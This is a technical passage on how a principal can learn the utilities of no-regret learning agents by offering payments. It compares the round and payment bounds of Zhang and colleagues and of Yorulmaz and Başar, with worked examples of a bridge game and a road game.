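Binary search can still work if the agent's regret is small within every stretch of constant payments, not only over the whole interaction. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) makes this assumption in a study of the Coase theorem. The theorem holds that parties affected by each other's actions can reach the outcome with the highest total welfare by bargaining. In the paper's version, one firm pollutes and another pays it to act differently, and both have to learn what their options are worth. The paying firm offers a constant payment for a batch of rounds, counts how often the polluter takes the action it is paid for, and then raises or lowers the offer.

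If the payment for B is more than ε above B's gap, the agent loses at least ε each time it doesn't play B. If its regret over a batch of N rounds is at most C√N, it can skip B at most C√N/ε times, which is less than half the batch once N exceeds 4C²/ε². If the payment is more than ε below the gap, the same bound limits how often the agent plays B. So when the payment and the gap differ by more than ε, the agent's majority choice in a batch that long shows which side of the gap the payment is on.

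With C = 1 and ε = 0.01, each batch takes 40,000 rounds. Seven batches for each of three actions take 840,000 rounds, more than the zero-sum method takes. Scheid and colleagues state the condition generally, using a regret bound of Ct^κ over a stretch of t rounds. At κ = 1/2, their batches must be slightly longer than order 1/ε². Early batches could be shorter because they test payments that are further apart. Yorulmaz and Başar use this idea, with a fresh context for each batch, to reduce the total to order mC²/ε².

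The assumption about stretches rules out both earlier problems. An agent can't use negative regret from one batch to offset regret in the next, and it can't keep playing B because of payments that have ended. The agent in the first table violates the assumption because it loses 0.05 in every round of the second stage. Scheid and colleagues show that the assumption holds, with high probability, for an adapted version of the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB). UCB plays the action with the highest average reward so far plus a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. The adapted version also adds the current payment, so it learns its own rewards from experience but responds to a new payment at once. The agents in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* also learn their rewards from experience and respond to new payments at once. Some of them also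 explore, with a probability that shrinks roughly as 1/√t after t rounds.

The constant C in the regret bound that Scheid and colleagues prove for the adapted UCB can be large. It is about 90 for three actions and a million rounds, and the length of a batch grows with C². The paying firm also loses more with a learning agent than with an exact one. Compared with knowing everything from the start, its total loss over T rounds is of order T^(3/4) up to logarithmic factors, rather than about √T.

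### Whether learning itself makes the agent hard to read

The agent in the lower-bound proof doesn't learn. It best-responds from the first round to fixed, slightly wrong utilities. Binary search would find those utilities to within 0.01 in 21 rounds, and the principal could then predict nearly all of the agent's choices, but it would not know whether the agent was making small mistakes. The lower bound therefore comes from the errors that the regret assumption permits. A principal that only wanted to influence this agent would lose little by ignoring the bound.

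If the principal knows how the agent learns, it may need far fewer rounds. Suppose an agent with two actions, A and B, uses multiplicative weights with a known learning rate η. After t rounds, the log odds of A against B are

η × (t × gap − total promised for B so far).

An error in the principal's estimate of the gap is magnified by a factor of ηt, which grows as the agent's record gets longer. If the principal adjusts the payments to keep the agent close to indifferent, the standard error of the estimate after T rounds is about √12/(ηT^(3/2)). With the usual rate of η = √(log 2/T), this is about 4.2/T. Reaching a standard error of ε therefore takes about 4.2/ε rounds, or 420 rounds for ε = 0.01, instead of a number that grows with 1/ε². The agent's long memory, which makes binary search fail, helps here because the principal knows exactly what it contains.

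Exact choice probabilities would reveal even more. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, consider agents that face noisy rewards and play each action with roughly the probability that it is the best one. In their model, the probability of action a is

q_a = v((μ_a − κ)/σ_a),

where μ_a is the agent's current estimate of the action's reward, σ_a is its uncertainty about that estimate, v is a known increasing function and κ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The uncertainty depends on the agent's initial beliefs, the amount of noise and how often it has tried each action, but not on the rewards it received. An observer who knows all this can invert v to recover μ_a − κ, and κ cancels when it compares two actions. It can therefore recover the gaps the agent believes in exactly, in every round, without paying anything. With estimated probabilities the method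 becomes unreliable once the agent plays one action nearly all the time, since a tiny error in a small probability then means a large error in the gap.

These are the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. If an agent has to discover its own utilities from noisy rewards, the principal can't learn them faster than the agent does. Suppose B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. The agent must play B about 2,400 times before the standard error of its average reward falls to 0.01. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues prove in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) that an observer who sees only the agent's actions faces a limit of this kind, even if it knows the agent's algorithm. If the agent plays an inferior action n times on average, the observer's expected error for that action is, in the worst case, at least about 1/(16√n). In this setting, a precision of ε therefore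 requires on the order of 1/ε² plays of that action, because the agent itself has to learn its utilities.

Watching without paying can be much slower still, because a good learner soon stops playing inferior actions. Standard algorithms play them only about log T times in T rounds, so the limit on the observer's error falls only as 1/√(log T). Some learners reveal almost nothing. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that tries actions at random for about T^(2/3) rounds and then commits to the one with the highest average reward. Its average regret goes to zero, but an observer learns only which action it judged best. Such an agent no longer has low regret once a principal can change the payments. If it has committed to A and the principal promises 1 for B, it loses 0.7 per round.

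Payments also give a learning agent a reason to keep trying its inferior actions. Under the zero-sum method, an action's payment falls when the agent plays it and rises when it doesn't. Over T rounds with m actions, the agent must play each action T/m times, give or take √(T/m), unless a payment reaches 0 or 2. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 3,275 to 3,392 plays of each, which is enough for an agent with noisy rewards to learn the value of even its worst action to within about 0.01.

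## Several learning agents, and why signals are needed

To measure one agent's utilities, the principal has to hold the other agents' actions fixed. This is harder when agents learn from experience than when they best-respond, and the payments that hold an agent's action fixed also affect how it behaves later, when the principal wants to study that agent. Zhang and colleagues solved this problem with signals. Yorulmaz and Başar later reduced the number of rounds by using many more signals and a stronger assumption about regret.

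### How holding an agent still spoils the next measurement

Suppose the principal is studying the first driver at the bridge and needs the second driver to wait for 10,000 rounds and then go for 10,000 rounds. It promises the second driver 2 for each round it waits in the first half and 2 for each round it goes in the second. A driver who adapts quickly collects the 2 in nearly every round, while one who always waits or always goes collects it in only half of them. If the second driver obeys throughout, it earns at least 18,000 more than it would have with either fixed action, so its regret is −18,000 or lower.

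The principal now studies the second driver's utilities and pays the first driver to wait. Going is then worth 0.1 more to the second driver than waiting, but the driver could act as if the gap were 0.5. It would lose at most 0.4 per round by doing this, so its regret would stay below zero for another 45,000 rounds, and the principal would record the wrong gap. The zero-sum method keeps an agent from building up much negative regret while the principal is studying it, but doesn't remove negative regret the agent built up earlier.

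A driver who adapts slowly causes the opposite problem. If the driver always plays the action that would have earned the most so far, it waits throughout the first half, and by the end of that half waiting has a lead of about 20,000. The payments for going reduce this lead by about 2 a round, so the driver keeps waiting for roughly another 10,000 rounds. The principal can see this, but meanwhile learns nothing about how the first driver responds to a driver who goes.

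Both problems grow with the number of agents. In the ten-agent game, the principal would hold the last agent in place for nine tenths of the interaction before reaching it.

### One signal for each purpose

In Zhang and colleagues' method, the principal can send each agent either the name of one of its actions or a special signal that marks the rounds in which the principal is studying that agent. A driver can therefore receive three different signals. In every round, the principal does the following.

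1. It sends the special signal to the agent under study and sets that agent's payments by the zero-sum method.
2. It sends every other agent a signal naming the action it wants, and promises 2 for that action.

The principal continues this for a phase of L rounds, then moves to the next combination of the other agents' actions. When it has covered all the combinations, it starts on the next agent.

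The assumption is that an agent's regret, counted separately for each signal, never exceeds C√T. The second driver's regret of −18,000 came from comparing rounds in which the principal paid for waiting with rounds in which it paid for going. These rounds now carry different signals, so they are no longer compared. When the second driver's turn comes, it has no history under the special signal.

Counting regret separately for each signal also limits how often an agent disobeys. A promised payment of 2 makes the named action better than any other by at least 1, so an agent's regret under a signal rises by at least 1 each time it disobeys. That regret never falls, because no other action ever earns more than the named one. Since the regret is at most C√T, the agent disobeys each signal at most C√T times. With C = 1 and a million rounds, the limit is 1,000 times per signal.

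The limit on regret has to hold throughout the interaction because the phases end at different times. Standard guarantees cover only the final round, but Zhang and colleagues show that this makes little difference. Suppose some sequence of rewards pushed an algorithm's regret above the limit halfway through. If all actions then earned the same for the rest of the interaction, the regret would still be above the limit in the final round, which the guarantee rules out.

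### From few lapses to an accurate estimate

The remaining step is to show that the lapses and the regret cause only a small error in every phase. For one agent i, with utilities centred as in the single-agent case, let e_k(a) be the amount by which action a's average earnings per round over phase k would have exceeded 1. If e_k(a) is close to zero for every action, the average payments in that phase reveal the agent's utilities.

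1. The other agents disobey at most nmC√T times in total, because there are fewer than n of them and each has at most m signals that name an action.
2. The principal's gradient descent ensures that, if the others had always obeyed, agent i would have earned at most L + √(mL) in each phase.
3. One lapse changes agent i's reward by at most 2. Over its first K phases, the agent therefore earns at most KL + K√(mL) + 2nmC√T.
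4. Its regret under the special signal is at most C√T, so no fixed action would have earned more than this amount plus C√T. Hence e_1(a) + … + e_K(a) is at most (K√(mL) + 3nmC√T)/L.
5. In each phase the e_k(a) add up to zero across the agent's actions. As with a single agent, the sums in step 4 can therefore be below zero by at most m times that bound.
6. The error in phase k is the difference between the sum up to phase k and the sum up to phase k − 1. It is therefore at most 2m(M√(mL) + 3nmC√T)/L.

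The whole procedure takes at most nML rounds, so the error falls as 1/√L. A phase length of order (m³M² + n³m⁴MC²)/ε² brings it down to ε, and the total number of rounds is

O((nm³M³ + n⁴m⁴M²C²)/ε²).

The M³ arises because all of an agent's phases share one special signal. The agent can build up negative regret of about √(mL) in each of many phases, which then offsets a large positive regret in a single phase. Using a new special signal for every phase would prevent this and reduce the first term to nm³M. The second term would stay, because the assumption allows regret of C√T under every signal, even one sent in only a few rounds.

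### Testing two payments at a time

Yorulmaz and Başar return to binary search and give every test a fresh context, so earlier payments don't affect it. Zhang and colleagues had noted in the first version of their paper that such a search was possible, but it would take on the order of log(1/ε)/ε² rounds per action. The logarithm arises because the payment being tested may lie very close to the gap, so an ordinary binary search has to make every test long enough to detect a difference of about ε, even at the start, when the gap could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

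The later method avoids this by testing two payments in each step. It keeps a bracket, an interval of width w that contains the gap, and tests one payment w/4 below the midpoint and another w/4 above it. The two payments are w/2 apart, so at least one of them is w/4 or more from the gap. In that test, the agent loses at least w/4 each time it picks the wrong action. Each test lasts 256C²/w² rounds.

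With C = 1 and a bracket from 0 to 1, the principal tests payments of 0.25 and 0.75 for 256 rounds each, so the agent's regret in each test is at most √256 = 16. Each test gets one of three labels.

- "Best" means that the agent played the paid action in at least 192 rounds.
- "Not best" means that it played the action in at most 64 rounds.
- "Inconclusive" covers everything in between.

Suppose the paid action is B, whose gap is 0.3. At a payment of 0.75, B is better than A by 0.45, so the agent can skip B at most 35 times before its regret exceeds 16, and the label must be "best". At a payment of 0.25, B is worse than A by 0.05. Playing B in all 256 rounds would give the agent a regret of only 12.8, which is below 16, so any label is possible.

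The labels allow for such mistakes. If a test is labelled "best" when the gap exceeds the payment by x, the agent lost x in at least 192 rounds. Then 192x is at most 16, so x is at most 1/12. A "best" label therefore means the gap is at most the payment plus 1/12. Likewise, a "not best" label means the gap is at least the payment minus 1/12. The possible results for B are as follows.

| Label at 0.25 | Label at 0.75 | New bracket | Width |
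|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Best | 0 to 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Not best | Best | 0.167 to 0.833 | 0.667 |
| Inconclusive | Best | 0 to 0.833 | 0.833 |

All three brackets contain 0.3. Yorulmaz and Başar prove that, whatever the gap is, the new bracket still contains it and is at most 5/6 as wide as the old one.

If the new width is 5/6, the next two tests take 369 rounds each, which is 1.44 times as long. If the bracket shrinks faster, the tests also lengthen faster. Each pair of tests is therefore at most about 0.69 times as long as the pair that follows it, and all the pairs together take at most 1/(1 − 0.69), or about 3.3, times as long as the last one. The last pair begins with a bracket wider than ε, so it takes at most 512C²/ε² rounds. That makes about 1,700C²/ε² rounds for each action and

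O(mC²/ε²)

for an agent with m actions, without the logarithm.

### The same search with other agents present

With several agents, the principal again promises 2 to everyone except the agent under study, and each of them also gets a fresh context for every test. In a test of N rounds, each of these agents disobeys at most C√N times. During a lapse, the difference in reward between two of the studied agent's actions can be off by as much as 2. The effect is the same as if the studied agent's own regret constant were

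D = C + 2(n − 1)C = (2n − 1)C

instead of C. The tests therefore have to be longer, at 1,024D²/w² rounds each. With C = 1, D is 3 at the bridge and 19 in the ten-agent game, so the first tests take 9,216 rounds at the bridge and about 370,000 rounds with ten agents. The principal counts the rounds in which the studied agent plays the paid action and all the others obey. Each pair of tests then shrinks the bracket to at most four fifths of its width, although Yorulmaz and Başar state the looser figure of nine tenths.

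The lengths add up as before, to order D²/ε² for each search. The principal runs one search for each of the M action profiles and each of the n agents, and D² is of order n²C², so the total is

O(Mn³C²/ε²).

### Comparing the two methods

The later bound grows in proportion to M instead of M³, and it has no separate powers of m. (Yorulmaz and Başar compare it with an even larger bound, from the first version of the earlier paper.) But both formulas leave out large constant factors, especially for the later method. The next table includes them. It gives the number of rounds that is always enough when C = 1 and ε = 0.01, worked out from the steps of the two proofs.

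| Game | Zhang and colleagues | Yorulmaz and Başar |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with three actions | 299,000 | 50 million |
| Two drivers at the bridge | 500 million | 4 billion |
| Ten agents with two actions each | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |

For a single agent with C = 1, the later guarantee is better only when there are more than about 36 actions. With ten agents it is about 100 times better, but neither guarantee gives a practical number.

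The two columns also rest on different assumptions about regret. Zhang and colleagues allow an agent's regret under each signal to reach C√T, where T is the total number of rounds in the interaction. Yorulmaz and Başar require it to stay below C√N, where N is the number of rounds in that context. If a context lasts 256 rounds out of a million, an agent with C = 1 may have a regret of up to 1,000 under Zhang and colleagues' assumption, but only 16 under Yorulmaz and Başar's.

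Some standard learners meet the earlier assumption but not the later one. Suppose an agent with two actions runs a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each signal, with the usual constant learning rate for a million rounds, about 0.0008. If one action is better by 0.5 in every round of a new context, then after 256 rounds the agent plays it only 53 per cent of the time and has a regret of about 60. An agent that learned quickly in a new context and slowed as its record grew could meet the later assumption.

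This difference accounts for much of the improvement. The two-payment search would also work under the earlier assumption if the tests were long enough to outweigh a regret of C√T. It would then need O(n⁴M²C²/ε²) rounds, which is worse than the later bound by a factor of nM. This bound is still smaller than that of Zhang and colleagues, but with the constants included, the search would need about 4 × 10¹⁹ rounds in the ten-agent game, about 2,000 times as many as their method. So in a game of that size, the later method's advantage depends entirely on its stronger assumption.

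Neither method is known to be optimal. The lower bounds of C²/(4ε²) and nM log(1/ε)/log M apply separately, and neither contains the product of M and 1/ε² that appears in both upper bounds. A method that learned about many action profiles at once might avoid that product.

### Whether real agents separate their records

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, treat learning under signals as a contextual bandit problem, in which an agent sees a signal, picks an action and learns only what that action earned. For an agent with m actions and S signals, some algorithms have total regret of order √(mST) over T rounds. If each signal appears in N rounds, the average regret per signal is of order √(mN), which grows with N at the rate Yorulmaz and Başar assume.

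The proofs require only the limit on regret, so an agent doesn't have to keep separate records for each signal. An agent that reads the promised payments and best-responds to them has no regret under any signal and needs no records. An agent could also use what it has learned about its own utilities under one signal to do better under the next. Problems arise with agents that keep responding to old payments, such as a learner that ignores the signals and keeps one running total for each action.

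An agent has good reason to heed the signals of Zhang and colleagues, because they are few, they recur for thousands of rounds, and an agent that ignores them misses many of the payments of 2. In the ten-agent game at a precision of 0.01, the later method can take 42 tests for each of 10,240 searches, so every agent may have to make about 430,000 fresh starts, compared with three signals in the earlier method.

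The principal can check part of the assumption during learning. It knows which action is best for an agent it is paying 2, so it can count that agent's lapses and check them against the limit. In the later method, at least one test in each pair must give a definite label if the assumption holds, so two inconclusive labels in the same pair also show that it has failed. But the principal can't directly check the regret of the agent under study, because it doesn't yet know that agent's utilities.

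People probably don't keep such experiences fully apart. In *Behavioral spillovers and cognitive load in multiple games*, Bednar, Chen and colleagues (2012) had subjects play two different games at the same time against different opponents. The subjects' strategies in one game changed in predictable directions depending on what the other game was. Two signals within a single game, with the same actions and the same opponents, would presumably be even harder to keep apart. Yorulmaz and Başar assume low regret in every context, and they list replacing this with a more standard assumption as an open problem.

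### Learning by payments alone

A principal that sends no signals would not need this assumption. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether payments alone are enough to learn a game with several no-regret agents. They argue that signals are vital to their own algorithm, but they do not prove that every other method needs them.

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) gives a related impossibility result for a game in which the principal's preferred equilibrium is mixed. Without giving advice, the principal can't steer the agents to that equilibrium unless its total payments grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This doesn't settle whether learning the agents' utility functions also requires advice, because a principal that only wants to learn can pay as much as it likes and doesn't need the agents to play any particular equilibrium.

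One crude method works without signals if the limit on regret holds throughout the interaction. The principal makes each phase much longer than all the earlier ones combined. An agent can earn at most 3 in a round, so its negative regret at the start of a phase is at most three times the number of rounds so far, and this has little effect on the average over a long enough phase. For a precision of 0.01, each phase would have to be at least 300 times as long as everything before it. The bridge game has four phases, so the last would be at least 27 million times as long as the first, and the ten-agent game has 5,120 phases. It is unclear whether a principal can learn by payments alone in a number of rounds that is polynomial in the size of the game.

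## Games with several moves, where only the path of play is seen

In a game with several moves, the principal sees only what the agents did along the path of play, not what they would have done elsewhere. This problem doesn't arise at the bridge, where each driver chooses once and a principal who sees the drivers' actions sees everything they decided. Yorulmaz and Başar extend the payment method to games with several moves. The number of rounds still grows with 1/ε², but it also depends on how often play reaches each decision and on how many complete plans the agents could follow.

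### A game with two moves

An extensive-form game is a tree. At each branching point, an agent's choice or a random draw determines the next branch, and every path ends in a utility for each agent. Suppose the first driver now begins by choosing a road. The numbers are the first driver's utilities.

```
First driver chooses a road
|-- motorway: 0.9
|-- bridge road
    |-- 9 times in 10 the bridge is empty: 0.95
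    |-- 1 time in 10 the drivers meet: each waits or goes
```

If the drivers meet, they get the utilities in the original bridge table. An information set is a group of points in the tree that an agent can't tell apart when it chooses. For example, the second driver can't see whether the first is about to wait or go, so those two points form one information set. The first driver has two information sets, or decision points for short, and the second has one. A plan names an action for each of an agent's decision points, including any that the plan's own earlier actions rule out, so the first driver has four plans and the second has two.

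The value of the bridge road depends on what the drivers would do if they met.

| At the bridge | Bridge road is worth | Compared with the motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.915 | +0.015 |
| First goes, second waits | 0.925 | +0.025 |
| First waits, second goes | 0.875 | −0.025 |
| Both go | 0.855 | −0.045 |

### Why the one-shot methods fail

One can treat each plan as a single action in a larger one-shot game, but the earlier methods would then require the principal to know which plan each agent chose. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* distinguishes a mediator who sees complete plans from one who sees only the path of play, and notes that in a one-shot game the two see the same thing. Zhang and colleagues say that their learning method requires the principal to observe the agents' strategies in every round, and they leave the case where the principal sees only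 the path of play to future work.

Suppose the principal wants to know which road the first driver would prefer if both drivers would wait at the bridge. It promises to pay the second driver 2 unless that driver goes when they meet. If the first driver takes the motorway every day, the second driver can plan to go and still collect 2 every time. The first driver has no regret either, because against this plan the bridge road is worth at most 0.875. The principal sees no disobedience and wrongly concludes that the first driver prefers the motorway even when the second would wait.

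No-regret agents may never visit large parts of the game tree. Noisy agents' utilities are easier to learn because these agents try every action now and then. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) recovers rewards in multi-stage zero-sum games from observed play alone, assuming that the agents are in a quantal response equilibrium and that rewards are linear in the unknown parameters.

### What the principal learns instead

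Yorulmaz and Başar have the principal prescribe a plan for every agent and then measure one decision point at a time. An action's conditional continuation value is the agent's expected utility once play has reached the decision point, if the agent takes that action there and everyone otherwise follows the prescribed plans. If the plans have both drivers wait, the first driver's continuation values are 0.9 for the motorway and 0.915 for the bridge road. At the bridge, they are 0.6 for waiting and 0.7 for going. As in one-shot games, the principal can learn only the differences between the actions' values.

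It does not try to learn the utility of each ending, and often it couldn't. Suppose half of the empty crossings happen in rain and are worth 0.93, while the rest are worth 0.97. The driver can't choose the weather, so only the average, 0.95, affects its choices.

The differences in continuation value are enough to check whether agents would follow a mediator's advice. Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges defined the relevant equilibrium in *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2008). The mediator draws a plan for every agent before the game starts, but reveals each recommendation only when the agent reaches the decision point it applies to.

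The first driver's choice of road can depend on when the mediator gives its advice. Suppose the mediator recommends the bridge road and waits until the drivers meet to give the advice from the earlier correlated equilibrium, which is worth 0.5 to each driver on average. The bridge road is then worth 0.905, so the first driver takes it. If the mediator gave all its advice at the start, a driver told to wait would expect only 0.4 from a meeting. The bridge road would then be worth 0.895, and the driver would take the motorway.

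To test for this equilibrium, Yorulmaz and Başar consider agents who follow the advice until they receive a particular recommendation, then switch to their own plan. The advice is an equilibrium if no agent can gain from any such switch. Celli, Farina and colleagues (2020) showed in *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* that if agents have little regret about these deviations, their average play comes close to such an equilibrium.

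The principal can calculate the gain from a switch by changing the agent's plan at one decision point at a time. Each change raises the agent's expected utility by

ρ × [v(new action) − v(old action)],

where v is the continuation value and ρ is the probability that play reaches the decision point under the current plans. Suppose the second driver waits and the first switches from "motorway, and wait at the bridge" to "bridge road, and go at the bridge". Changing the road adds 1 × 0.015, and changing the action at the bridge adds 0.1 × 0.1. The total is 0.025, which matches the table. The principal then averages such gains over the plans that the mediator might draw. If every continuation value is accurate to within ε, up to a constant at each decision point, the estimated gain for an agent with k decision points is off by at most 2kε.

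### The payment rule

The principal measures each difference with the same two-payment search as before, using a fresh context for every test, but the payments now depend on the whole path of play. Every agent except the one under study receives a fixed amount B, at least 2, or nothing if it visibly departs from its prescribed plan.

The agent under study is free to choose at the decision point being tested. Its payment has four cases, where Δ is the payment level under test.

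| What the principal sees | Payment |
|---|---|
| The agent departs from its plan at another decision point | 0 |
| The agent keeps to its plan elsewhere, but another agent departs from its own | B + 1 |
| Everyone keeps to the plans, and the agent takes the tested action | B |
| Everyone keeps to the plans, and the agent doesn't take the tested action, or play never reaches the decision point | B − Δ |

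The last two cases make the tested action worth Δ more than its alternatives, just as in a one-shot game. The zero payment gives the agent a reason to follow its plan elsewhere, because by deviating it would lose more than any utility it could gain.

The payment of B + 1 deals with plans that the principal never sees. Suppose the principal tests the motorway when both drivers should wait at the bridge. The motorway's true gap is 0.015, so at Δ = 0.005 the driver should still prefer the bridge road. With B = 2, the first driver's expected rewards are as follows.

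| | Motorway | Bridge road, if the second driver would wait | Bridge road, if the second driver would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra payment | 2.90 | 2.91 | 2.87 |
| With the extra payment | 2.90 | 2.91 | 2.97 |

Without the extra payment, a first driver who always takes the motorway has no regret if the second driver secretly plans to go. With the payment, the bridge road is better by at least 0.01 whatever the second driver plans, so the first driver builds up regret by staying on the motorway. In general, another agent's deviation can lower the agent's utility by at most 1, and the extra payment makes up for that loss. The extra payment doesn't distort the results much, because once play reaches the bridge, the second driver loses its own payment each time it goes, and its regret limit allows only a limited number of these lapses.

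### What a rare decision point costs

If play reaches a decision point once in ten rounds, the agent can take the tested action there in only about a tenth of all rounds, however much it likes that action. The principal therefore counts only the rounds in which play reached the decision point and everyone kept to the plans elsewhere. The thresholds for labelling a test are still three quarters and one quarter, applied to the share of these rounds in which the agent took the tested action.

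Rare decision points also need much longer tests. Ignoring the other agents and random variation, suppose that C = 1 and the tested payment is 0.25 away from the gap. Each mistake loses 0.25, so a regret limit of √N allows 4√N mistakes in N rounds. If play reaches the decision point every round, 256 rounds are enough to keep mistakes down to a quarter of the visits. If play reaches it once in ten rounds, there are only N/10 visits, and the test needs 25,600 rounds, which is 100 times as many rounds and 10 times as many visits. This is because the regret limit grows with the total number of rounds, but the agent can make all its permitted mistakes in the few rounds that reach the decision point.

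This explains the factor of 1/ρ² in the bound that Yorulmaz and Başar prove. With C and logarithmic factors left out, the number of rounds that is enough, with high probability, is

J n² / (ρ_min² ε²).

Here ρ_min is the smallest reach probability among decision points that play can reach under the prescribed plans. J is the number of queries. Each query consists of a set of prescribed plans, one agent, a decision point that play can reach under those plans, and an action there. The road game has 32 queries, 16 of them at the bridge. For C = 1, B = 2, ε = 0.01 and a failure probability of 5 per cent, the full bound is about 6 × 10¹⁴ rounds, and the queries at the bridge account for 99 per cent of it.

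A principal that only wants to check incentives can avoid most of this work. An error at a decision point affects the gain from a switch only in proportion to ρ, so a precision of ε/ρ is enough there. Substituting this into the bound for each query cancels the factor of 1/ρ². In the road game, accepting a precision of 0.1 at the bridge would reduce the total about fiftyfold. The principal would need the full precision only to predict what the drivers do when they meet.

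### How many rounds are necessary

Yorulmaz and Başar also prove that, in the worst case, learning all the continuation values takes at least on the order of the largest of three quantities.

- J log(1/ε)/log J comes from counting bits, as in one-shot games. In the example behind it, the agents move one after another without seeing each other's actions, so the game is really a one-shot game drawn as a tree.
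- C²/ε² comes from an agent that acts on slightly wrong utilities while staying within its regret limit.
- log(1/(2δ))/ρ_min, where δ is the permitted failure probability, is new. Two games can differ only in what happens after a rare decision point, and until play gets there the principal can't tell them apart. For a point reached once in ten rounds and δ = 0.05, this takes at least 22 rounds.

Yorulmaz and Başar's upper bound matches these lower bounds up to logarithmic factors only in its dependence on ε, though they describe the match without this restriction. The upper bound contains the product of J, 1/ρ_min² and 1/ε², whereas the lower bound is the largest of three separate terms.

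Combining the ideas behind the last two terms closes part of the gap. If an agent's utilities are wrong by d at a decision point that play reaches with probability ρ, its expected regret grows by at most ρd a round. The agent can stay within its regret limit over T rounds with an error of d = C/(ρ√T), and the argument used for one-shot games then gives a lower bound of C²/(4ρ²ε²) rounds. With C = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2,500 rounds for a point reached every time and 250,000 for one reached a tenth of the time. This factor of 100 comes from the regret assumption, not the method. If the agent's regret limit at the bridge grew only with its visits there, the factor would be 10.

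The number of queries is a more serious problem. An agent with k decision points and two actions at each has 2^k plans, and the method goes through every combination of the agents' plans. Half of the 32 queries in the road game are unnecessary duplicates, because the prescribed action at the decision point being tested doesn't affect the result.

The waste can be far greater in the game behind the third lower bound, where a series of coin flips decides which decision point play reaches and the game ends after a single choice. With 20 decision points, this game has only 40 endings and 20 differences to learn. But it has about a million combinations of plans, so the method would run 42 million queries and measure the same 20 differences over and over. A method that used the structure of the tree could skip nearly all of these queries. In other games, the continuation values do differ from one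 combination of plans to the next, and the bit-counting bound shows that in the worst case the number of rounds must grow almost in proportion to J.

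## What learning costs in payments, and steering agents afterwards

The methods described so far save rounds rather than money. A principal on a tight budget might prefer a slow method that pays little, and such a method exists for a single agent that responds exactly. With several agents, no method can cost much less than one payment per round. Once the principal knows the game, however, it can often steer the agents to an outcome it likes at very little cost.

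### Raising the offer step by step

The principal pays only when the agent accepts an offer, so it can keep payments low by starting with small offers. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues have the principal watch one unpaid round to find the agent's best action. For each other action, the principal then raises the offered payment in steps of ε until the agent switches. The accepted offer is at most ε above the gap between the agent's utility for its best action and for that one. With m actions, the total payment is therefore at most the sum of the gaps plus mε.

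For the agent whose actions A, B and C are worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the gaps between A and the other two actions are 0.3 and 0.7. They add up to 1, so the bound is 1.03 at ε = 0.01. The number of rounds is of order m/ε instead of m log(1/ε). A compromise is to use steps of 0.1 until the agent accepts, then go back one step and continue in steps of 0.01.

| Search | Rounds | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
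| Binary search | 15 | 3.66 |
| Steps of 0.1, then 0.01 | At most 41 | At most 2.22 |
| Steps of 0.01 | At most 103 | At most 1.02 |

All this assumes the agent responds to each offer at once. The zero-sum method for no-regret agents costs about 1 per round, because the promised payments average 1 and the agent ends up playing every action about equally often. Guaranteeing a precision of 0.01 takes 299,000 rounds, so it would cost about 299,000.

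### Paying one agent to learn about the others

With several agents, the principal can no longer always save money by taking more rounds. Suppose a gatekeeper joins a game and can open or close it. If the gatekeeper opens it, the other agents get their usual utilities and the gatekeeper gets 0. If the gatekeeper closes it, the others get 0 whatever they do and the gatekeeper gets 1. The others' actions reveal something about their utilities only when the game is open, and the principal has to pay the gatekeeper at least 1 each time to open it.

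If the other agent is the three-action agent, the slow search in steps of 0.01 goes from being the cheapest method for one agent to the most expensive for two. It costs up to 103 for the gatekeeper, while binary search costs 15 for the gatekeeper and 3.66 for the agent.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a general bound. The round complexity RC(n, ε) is the fewest rounds that suffice to ε-learn every game of a given size with n agents, and the payment complexity PC(n, ε) is the smallest total payment that suffices. Take any method for learning games with n agents, and use it to learn a game with n − 1 real agents by simulating the gatekeeper. While the simulated gate is closed, the real agents aren't needed, since agents who get 0 from the game simply take whichever action pays most. The method consults the real agents only when the gate is open, which must happen at least RC(n − 1, ε)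 times in the worst case and costs at least 1 each time. In the other direction, no agent needs more than a constant payment per round. Up to constant factors, therefore,

RC(n − 1, ε) ≤ PC(n, ε) ≤ n · RC(n, ε).

The bounds hold for both rationalizable play and no-regret learning. By the earlier bit-counting bound, learning the ten-agent game with an added gatekeeper to a precision of 0.01 costs at least about 2,250. The method for exact agents costs far more, even without a gatekeeper. It pays nine agents 2 each per round for 71,680 rounds, or about 1.3 million in total.

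The lower bound is for the worst case. It costs less to keep agents at a given action when they care less about their own actions than the gatekeeper does. The bound also assumes that each agent's payment depends only on its own action. If payments can also depend on the other agents' actions, some promised payments never have to be made.

### Promises that cost nothing

In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) consider an outsider who knows the agents' utilities and can promise payments for whole action profiles, but can't change the rules of the game. They assume only that agents avoid weakly dominated actions.

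Suppose the principal wants the first driver at the bridge to go and the second to wait. It promises the first driver 0.3 for going if the second also goes, and promises the second driver 0.2 for waiting if the first also waits. Each driver is now better off doing what the principal wants, whatever the other does. The first goes and the second waits, so neither condition for payment is met and the principal pays nothing.

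The cheapest way to bring about an action profile z in this manner costs

k(z) = Σ_i max over b_i of [U_i(b_i, z_−i) − U_i(z)],

which adds up how much each agent could gain by deviating alone. Monderer and Tennenholtz conclude that an action profile costs nothing exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. For both drivers to wait, the price is 0.2, or 0.1 each. If the principal would accept any of several outcomes, finding the cheapest way to get one of them is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method.

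No-regret agents may play dominated actions in some rounds, and an action that is only slightly worse than the best one adds little to their regret. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* therefore adds a small bonus α. An agent that plays its part in the target equilibrium receives a payment of α if everyone else does too, and 1 + α if someone else doesn't. Its part is then better than any other action by at least α in every round. If the agent's total regret is at most C√T, it can deviate in at most C√T/α rounds.

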